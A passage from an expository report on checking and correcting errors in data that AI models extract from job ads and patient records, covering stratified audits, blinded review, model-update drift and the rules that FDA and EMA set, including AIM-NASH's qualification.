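Farahat's single-author preprint on pay and remote work, cited earlier as an example of bias that more data cannot remove, shows how badly such a check can mislead. A small language model, Qwen 2.5, labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. Judged by the text of the advertisements, about 95% of its "remote" labels were right, but it missed 55% of the 4,787 jobs that employers had marked as remote in a separate field. Remote jobs paid about 9% more than similar on-site jobs according to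 the model's labels, and about 15% more after correction.

Farahat tested which errors biased the estimate by treating the employers' field as correct and fixing one kind of error at a time. Fixing the false positives left the estimate far too low, while fixing the misses made it almost exactly right. When he kept the number of misses in each group of similar jobs but chose the missed jobs at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. So which jobs the model missed mattered more than how many. It tended to find short advertisements with "remote" at the top and miss long ones where the word appeared only once, which were usually for better-paid jobs. A language model could miss heart attacks in long hospital records in the same way, and patients with long records tend to be sicker.

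Farahat's calculations show that false positives usually do more harm than false negatives when the condition is rare and the AI's errors are random. A team can find out which kind of error does more harm in its own dataset only by reading some unmarked records.

Misses are hard to find because they are scattered among many correctly unmarked records. Farahat calculates that a simple random sample of 250 advertisements would contain only about 18 misses. He therefore divided the advertisements into ten groups by how likely the model was to label a job remote, given its industry, level and type of work. He then split each group into marked and unmarked advertisements and drew a sample from each of the resulting parts, called strata.

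After a pilot, Neyman's allocation rule sets the number of additional records to read in each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by the spread of the errors found there. If the pilot found no errors in a stratum, Farahat uses the rule of three to allow for some.

The same design would help in the heart attack study. Suppose that 5,000 of the unmarked patients had a raised troponin level, a blood sign of heart damage, and that most of the missed heart attacks were among them. Neyman's rule would then divide 1,000 readings roughly as follows:

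| Stratum | Records | Records read | Patients each reading stands for | Errors readers would expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 3,000 | 140 | 21 | 12 false heart attacks |
| Unmarked, raised troponin | 5,000 | 330 | 15 | 66 missed heart attacks |
| Other unmarked | 42,000 | 530 | 79 | 3 missed heart attacks |

Weighting these errors by the numbers in the fourth column again gives a corrected rate of about 8.0%. The margin of error falls from 1.1 points to about 0.8, roughly what the researchers would get by doubling the size of a simple random sample. The last row is the weakest part of the estimate, because one more or one fewer missed heart attack there would change the estimated total by 79 patients. In a study comparing treatments, the researchers would also need to split each stratum by treatment.

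### Readers who do not know the outcome

In Farahat's study, the readers had to decide whether a job was remote without seeing its salary, because a reader who expects remote jobs to pay well may be more willing to call a well-paid job remote. The correction would then bias the result toward that expectation.

He had reason to worry, because the first 200 advertisements had been read with the salary visible. When the human reader reread them with the salary hidden, the link between salary and being called remote was only about a third as strong. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample was only 200 advertisements. The AI reader showed no such effect.

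Hiding the outcome can also remove evidence. Farahat first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but this removed the only clue to remote work in 6–12% of the advertisements. He later hid only the amounts. In a medical study, readers who check whether a patient took a drug should not see whether the patient later had a heart attack, and readers who check for heart attacks should not know the treatment. A discharge letter may mention both in one sentence, so it takes care to hide one without losing the other.

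The audit covered 650 advertisements. The corrected pay gap has a margin of error from about 8% to 21%, which includes the uncorrected 9%, so the audit alone does not prove that the original estimate was wrong. The employers' own field gives stronger evidence that it was, because it put the gap at 16% and the correction did not use that field to set labels where the text was clear.

Farahat's simulations also show that a team must read four times as many records to halve the audit's contribution to the margin of error. Improving the AI's labels can reduce the reading needed. Many remote jobs gave only "United States" as their location, and a simple rule that counted every job with that location as remote raised the share of remote jobs found from 45% to 72%. With the better labels, the corrected estimate was as precise as one from an audit roughly 1.8 times as large, whereas with the original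 labels and no careful allocation of the readings, it was no more precise than the audit alone.

### Tests on patients with HIV and cancer

Two medical studies tested this kind of correction on datasets in which people had checked every patient's data. This let the researchers hide most of the checked answers, use the rest to make the correction, and compare the result with the full review. The errors came from health records and diagnosis codes, not from AI, but the correction does not depend on how an error arose.

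Barnatchez and colleagues used the records of 1,310 people with HIV at a Vanderbilt University clinic in Nashville to study whether starting HIV drugs within a month of the first visit changed the risk of an AIDS-defining illness over the next three years. The unchecked records were wrong about early treatment for 4.1% of patients and about the illness for 12.5%. Using these records, the researchers estimated that early treatment raised the risk by 3.9 percentage points. Using the checked data, they estimated that it lowered the risk by 1.1 points, which agrees with what trials have found.

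The team then repeatedly sampled 10% to 50% of the patients. Patients whose unchecked records showed an AIDS-defining illness were twice as likely to be sampled as those whose records showed neither the illness nor early treatment. This gave the samples more informative cases, and the analysis can correct for the unequal chances because the researchers set them. The corrected estimates were somewhat biased in the smallest samples, but less so as the samples grew.

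In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied 1,026 cancer patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago who received immune checkpoint inhibitors. These drugs help the immune system attack the tumour but can also make it attack healthy organs. The study examined whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to suffer these side effects.

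Diagnosis codes identified only 26% of the patients with an autoimmune disease and wrongly marked two-thirds of the patients without side effects as having them. The hazard ratio was 1.53 (1.12–2.09) with the codes alone, a clear increase in risk, but 0.93 (0.67–1.29) with the full review of the records, which shows no clear effect. A doctor who believed the first figure might have withheld a useful drug from patients with an autoimmune disease.

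When Xie and colleagues kept the checked answers for only about 15% of patients, their corrected estimate was close to the one from the full review. But that estimate was an average over 100 repetitions. A real team would draw only one sample of about 150 patients, and only a dozen or so of them would have an autoimmune disease. By a rough calculation from the published interval, a single corrected estimate might have ranged from about 0.4 to 2.1, which is too wide to rule out the false result of 1.53.

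Because the codes were so inaccurate, they also added little to the checked sample. For autoimmune disease, the corrected interval was only 6.0% narrower than the interval from the checked patients alone. For one group of drugs, it was 23.1% narrower. A good language model would probably be more accurate than the codes, which would narrow the interval more.

### When the correction fails

Researchers have to know each record's chance of being sampled, and no record's chance can be zero. If they leave out the longest records to save time, the sample contains no information about the AI's errors in those records. Samples chosen for convenience have the same problem. A hospital may already have reliable answers for patients who joined a registry, but these patients may have unusually complete notes, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. As with the missing blood tests in genetic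 studies, researchers can adjust for sampling chances that depend on recorded facts, but not for those that depend on the unknown answer itself. Song and colleagues point out that in the second case, even the human-checked sample alone is biased.

As in any validation, the researchers must also keep the sample separate from the records they use to develop the AI system, or the correction will be too small. *CONTEXT-PCa* plans to test the instructions on other records and finalize them before anyone uses the validation sample.

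The human answers have to be right, because the correction moves the result towards them. If the readers in the heart attack study overlooked ten of the 25 heart attacks that the AI had missed, they would count 70 cases instead of 80, and the corrected rate would be 7.0% instead of 8.0%. The interval (6.1% to 7.9%) would be narrower than before and would exclude the 8.0% that careful readers would have found. The result would seem more precise because mistakes that the readers share with the AI look like agreement. Independent double reading reduces this risk, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) treats errors in the human answers as a separate statistical problem, but neither approach can recover heart attacks that doctors never recorded.

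People need to check far more records when an outcome is rare. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain complication and the AI misses 30% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 74% chance of containing none of the misses. If the sample also contains no false alarms, the correction is zero and the usual formula gives a very narrow confidence interval, even though the AI's total is too low by almost a third. Sampling likely cases more heavily would help, but people would still need to read many of the remaining records.

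Researchers who buy data collected by AI may be unable to apply the correction. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) points out that vendors often supply summaries of accuracy but not the checked records. It proposes a way to correct hazard ratios from such summaries and lists the figures that a vendor should report. This is better than no correction, but overall error rates cannot show whether the AI made more mistakes in patients who later died. Finding out requires linking the checked records to the outcomes, which a vendor could do without releasing the records.

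A checked sample from one hospital can't be used to correct another hospital's data, because the AI's errors may differ between them. Suppose the rate the AI reports is 2 percentage points too low at the first hospital, where doctors write long notes. At a second hospital, where the software copies old diagnoses into new notes, the AI reports 7% when the true rate is 6%. Adding the first hospital's 2 points would raise the second hospital's figure to 9% and triple its error. A study of 20 hospitals therefore needs checked records from all 20. With 50 checked records from each, researchers could correct the average across the hospitals, weighted by hospital size, but they could not reliably tell which hospitals had the worst data.

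## Preventing errors from reaching results: timing, model changes and regulators' rules

A check can keep errors out of a published result only if someone finishes it before publication. Critics found impossible figures in the Surgisphere study within a week of its publication, but trials were already being paused.

To keep errors out of the results, researchers have to finish checking before the data lock, after which nobody may change the data without leaving a record. They also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, because a team that has spent a year on a dataset will be tempted to call a poor score good enough. The people who check need the original notes or scans, because from the finished table they can only judge whether the data look plausible. Someone who gains nothing from publication needs the power to stop the analysis.

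TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes an independent team of this kind at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group that uses more than 100 AI applications. The team tests the riskier tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. It makes recommendations to the group's AI governance team, so it can prevent harm only if that team acts on them.

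### One study from plan to result

Suppose researchers want to compare heart attacks in 50,000 patients taking a new drug or an old one, and a language model will extract the data from hospital notes. They could schedule the checks like this:

| Month | Work | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the plan | Hospitals confirm which records they will supply | Do not start |
| 2 | Choose a model | Test it on public records with reliable labels | Try another model |
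| 3 | Write the prompts | Read some records informally | Reword the prompts |
| 4 | Lock the model and prompts | Two blinded readers review a new sample from both drug groups, including unmarked records | Return to month 3, then draw another sample |
| 5 | Extract all the data | Look for impossible dates, compare totals with a registry, link deaths to a register | Trace the fault and extract again |
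| 6 | Keep the main result hidden | Test control outcomes and reproduce a published trial | Investigate before going on |
| 7 | Lock the data | An independent statistician confirms that every check met its limit | Do not run the analysis |
| 8 | Calculate the drug's effect | Correct it with the checked sample | Report the uncorrected and corrected results |

After a failure in month 4, the team needs another sample because it will have changed the prompts to fix the errors in the first sample. The checks in month 6 come before the main result because researchers look less carefully for mistakes once they have seen an answer they like.

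A stopping rule can also apply to only part of a study. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives the example of an algorithm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a periodic analysis suggests that the algorithm harms one group of patients, the researchers stop using it for that group, retrain it and continue with the others. In the heart attack study, the team could exclude a hospital whose notes the model misreads, but only if it decides to do so before seeing the drug's effect.

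### Choosing a limit before the test

A sensible limit depends on how much an error would change the result. If the drug has no effect and the AI records no false heart attacks, the observed risk ratio equals the AI's sensitivity in the new-drug group divided by its sensitivity in the old-drug group. If sensitivity is 80% in the old-drug group and the team can tolerate a 10% distortion, sensitivity in the new-drug group must be within 8 percentage points of that, between 72% and 88%.

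With n real heart attacks checked in each group, the margin of error for the gap is approximately:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

Reducing this margin to 8 points takes about 192 heart attacks in each group. If one patient in ten has a heart attack, a simple random sample would need about 1,920 records per group. For a tolerance of 5%, these rise to 768 heart attacks and 7,680 records. Sampling likely cases more heavily would reduce the number of records to read, but a strict limit would still require many.

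The plan also has to cover unclear results. If the team finds a gap of 3 points with a margin of error of 8, the true gap could be as large as 11, so the data have not passed. The team can then read more records or have people judge every heart attack.

### Why a passed check expires

The result of a check applies to one model, one set of prompts and one kind of record. It may no longer hold if a company updates its model, if a researcher rewords a prompt to fix errors in one variable and introduces errors in another, or if a hospital replaces its record software and begins copying old diagnoses into new notes.

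Updating a model partway through a study can bias the results, even if the update makes the model more accurate. Suppose the first version finds 80% of heart attacks in records from 2024, and the updated version finds 90% in records from 2025. Doctors are switching from an old drug to a new one, so 80% of the new drug's patients come from 2025, compared with 20% of the old drug's patients. The model therefore finds 88% of heart attacks in the new-drug group and 82% in the old-drug group. If the new drug had no effect on the heart, it would still appear to raise the risk of a heart attack by about 7%, although the model was equally accurate for both drugs in each year. Running one version on all the records would remove this bias.

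Researchers can do that only if they have kept the version. *TumorBoard* (2026), which describes an AI system for decisions about brain tumours, lists what to save: the model, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the random seed, a number that lets others repeat the same random choices. The system stores the model and prompt as hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original. Researchers can use a hash to detect a change but not to recover the original. A hospital can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but it loses access to a model on a company's servers if the company withdraws it.

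Saved records also help after someone finds a fault. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform on which clinicians had created 752 reusable tasks and run them 15,322 times. The software logged every run with its answer and citations, so staff could retest a task after a model change and identify who might have relied on a faulty task.

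When only the model changes, the team can run the new version on the records that people have already read, and can also compare the old and new versions on the whole dataset. If the two versions disagree on 400 of 50,000 patients, one reader at the pace of the bowel disease study could review them in about 63 hours. This would show what the update changed, but not the mistakes that both versions make.

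When the hospital changes its software, the old sample no longer represents the new notes, so people have to read a new sample. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggested "sunset" clauses, under which a licence lapses on a fixed date unless the system passes validation again. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposed repeating validation at regular intervals and whenever monitoring detects a shift. A study team needs both scheduled checks and monitoring, because scheduled checks can miss a software change made the week after a check, and monitoring can miss a slow decline.

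### AEGIS, a set of rules for model updates

In October 2026, a team at Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm published AEGIS, software that applies such rules automatically (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). They designed it for medical AI that its makers retrain on new data. After each retraining, AEGIS checks whether the new version is fit for use, then approves it, approves it conditionally, refers it for clinical review or rejects it. It separately checks whether the version already in use has become unsafe and, if so, raises an alarm.

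The team tested AEGIS on past data from 20,336 intensive care patients, using a model that detects sepsis. They evaluated every version of the model on the same 4,067 patients, whose data they never used for training.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | Approve | No |
| 6 | A second hospital | 81% | Approve with conditions | No |
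| 7 | Contaminated with data from the second hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 82% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 43% | Reject | Yes |

Afdideh and colleagues constructed rounds 6 to 10 to trigger particular decisions, so the table shows only that the software follows its rules. Round 8 gives some reason to doubt that the rules are good, because AEGIS approved a version that found fewer cases than the one it had just sent for clinical review. According to the team's own analysis, the approved version would also have gone to clinical review without the separate alarm.

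The second test used brain tumour scans from 2,601 people, with real differences between groups of patients. AEGIS rejected the last five of 12 updates. The first rejected update scored 0.723 for how well the model outlined tumours, above the safety minimum of 0.676 but below the 0.742 of the version in use. A fixed minimum alone would have let the model get gradually worse.

The team also tested whether AEGIS could detect that sepsis data came from a different hospital. With 100 patients per batch, its score for unusual data separated the two hospitals perfectly, but no batch reached the alert level the team had set in advance. With 200 patients, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached it, and with 500, all of them did. There were no false alarms. A small hospital could therefore collect faulty data for months before an alert.

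Neither test involved extracting facts from notes. A research team could adapt the method by tracking the length of notes or the share of patients that the AI marks. But the score measures only whether the input data have changed, not whether the right answer has. If cardiologists adopt a new definition of a heart attack and the notes look much as before, the AI may keep applying the old definition without triggering an alert. People would discover this only by reading recent records.

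### What regulators require and what they recommend

No regulator has set a general minimum accuracy for data that AI extracts from patient records. The most detailed advice is in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a January 2025 draft about AI that produces evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed it as a draft in June 2026, and even a final version would not bind companies.

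In the draft's seven steps, the company defines the question, the AI's exact role and the risk, then plans its tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the AI is good enough for that role. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the AI and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, an AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI checks how full vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong volume would be serious, but the factory relies less on the AI, so the risk is medium.

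By the same reasoning, an AI that alone decides who had a heart attack in a drug study is high-risk, and having physicians review its decisions lowers the risk. FDA recommends test data independent of the development data, confidence intervals for every accuracy figure, and a description of the reference standard's quality. If people work with the AI, the company should test them together. If the AI fails, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or stop using the AI for that purpose.

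FDA's July 2024 guidance on health records and insurance claims deals more directly with extraction. It recommends that the study protocol describe any AI used to obtain data from notes, and that companies validate key variables such as treatment and outcome. In December 2025, the agency announced that it would no longer always require companies to submit identifiable patient data when they use real-world evidence (evidence from routine care) for certain medical devices, and that it would consider a similar change for drugs. This makes large anonymised databases easier to use. It may also leave FDA's reviewers unable to trace a doubtful entry to a patient's notes, so whoever holds the records has to trace such entries before FDA's review.

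In a September 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said it does not accept models that keep learning during the late-stage trials used to decide whether a drug reaches the market. It expects companies to lock and document the models before anyone opens the data used to test the drug.

ICH E6(R3) is the current international standard for conducting clinical trials. Companies following it should match their checks to the risks, validate their computer systems and keep a record of every change to the data. They should also not have sole control of incoming data, because they could then change it unnoticed. The standard covers AI only as a type of computer system.

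FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), describes traceable data as a "mandatory" prerequisite under these principles. But another firm, McGuireWoods, notes that the principles are not even formal guidance. The duty to keep traceable data comes from older rules:

| Document | Legal force |
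|---|---|
| US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Binding for records that FDA's regulations require |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Binding for drug trials, including the principles of good clinical practice |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation and AI Act | Binding for medical devices and high-risk AI systems |
| ICH E6(R3) | Guidance in the US; in the EU, companies must take it into account |
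| FDA's 2024 guidance on health records | Recommendation |
| FDA's 2025 draft on AI | Recommendation, not yet final |
| EMA's reflection paper and the joint principles | Recommendation |

A model that only extracts data for research may not count as a medical device or a high-risk system. Academics who publish a study of existing records without submitting it to a regulator therefore face few of these rules, although doctors may act on their results. In practice, journals and the researchers themselves decide whether to ask for a validation sample.

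### AIM-NASH and the liver biopsy

Regulators have examined one AI tool for trial data, AIM-NASH, in unusual depth. Made by the Boston company PathAI, it scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists use these biopsies to judge who can join a trial and whether the drug worked, but they often disagree with each other and with their own earlier scores.

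EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built and tested its tool. One set of models learned to mark features on tissue images, and another learned from the judgments of ten liver pathologists how to turn those features into scores. PathAI set pass marks in advance, tested the tool on two sets of images in turn, neither of which it had used for training, and locked the tool before the main validation.

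Two pathologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. PathAI compared individual pathologists' scores, with and without the tool, against that standard. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* reports that the validation covered 13,000 independent readings and more than 1,400 biopsies from four international trials.

| Feature | Score | Result with AI, compared with individual pathologists |
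|---|---|---|
| Fat in the liver | 0–3 | No worse, within a margin set in advance |
| Inflammation | 0–3 | Better |
| Ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) | 0–2 | Better |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0–4 | No worse, within a margin set in advance |

The AI helped most with the features on which pathologists disagree most. Its main strength is consistency. In an earlier study, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the tool reproduced its own scores perfectly but agreed with the expert consensus only about as often as an average pathologist did (82% against 81%). This consistency also means any systematic error recurs in every similar biopsy.

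PathAI also applied the tool to finished drug trials. According to the review, it reproduced or strengthened the main findings and detected some treatment effects that the pathologists' scores had not shown. This could have happened because the drugs worked and the tool's scores had less random error, or because the tool mistook some harmless change caused by the drug for healing. The new findings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. EMA considered the reanalyses valuable and concluded that they made the results clearer without introducing bias.

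In early 2025, EMA accepted the AI tool AIM-NASH for choosing participants and measuring outcomes in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. The acceptance covers only the locked version of the tool, used with images from one model of scanner. A major change may require a new qualification, and a company that uses a version with minor changes has to document them when it applies to sell its drug. In December, FDA (2025) also qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool it had qualified for drug development. FDA described the evidence more modestly than EMA did, saying that pathologists using the tool matched the expert consensus about as well as pathologists working alone.

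Both agencies leave the final score to a pathologist, who confirms that the sample is usable, looks for anything else of note, and accepts or rejects each of the AI's four scores. But she sees those scores before deciding, so they may anchor her judgment, as in the heart ultrasound trial. MASH trials often have several experts read the biopsies independently, but EMA's terms call for a single central pathologist, so there may be no second reader to notice a mistake she accepts. A trial could guard against this by having another pathologist score a random share of the biopsies without the AI, then comparing the errors in the two treatment groups.

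### Whether checking costs more than it saves

PathAI first met FDA about the tool in January 2020, according to dates it gave EMA, so FDA qualification took almost six years. If every AI system needed as much testing, few research teams would save anything by using one. Mount Sinai faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Its staff may have to map how each tool is used, design and run the tests, and set up monitoring. Its digital chief told TechTarget that the hospital group cannot yet automate the whole process.

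For data extraction, the objection is strongest in small studies. At 9.4 minutes per patient, one person would need about 7,800 hours to abstract 50,000 records by hand. If two people each checked the same 1,000 records, they would need about 310 hours in total, or 4% of that time. But in a study of 1,000 patients, having two people each check 500 records takes as many hours in total as having one person abstract all 1,000. That team would do better to have clinicians correct the AI's draft for every patient, or not to use AI.

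Checking also takes less effort overall if its extent depends on how much harm an error would do. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug trials, assigns each use a risk category, which determines the tests, the monitoring and the events that require a new validation. Similarly, in Scout, a clinician who creates a task for personal use reviews every answer, while a task for the whole health system needs formal approval and continuous checks. Only two of the 752 tasks had completed that approval, and nobody had independently validated the thresholds.

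In the heart attack study, the team might read only 100 records to check a list of possible participants, because staff will examine each candidate anyway. It would spend most of its hours checking heart attacks and treatments, where errors can create a false benefit. This answers the objection well as long as the data are used for their original purpose. If another team later uses a lightly checked smoking variable to study whether smokers respond worse to the drug, an error that hardly mattered before could determine the result. That team has to check the variable again.
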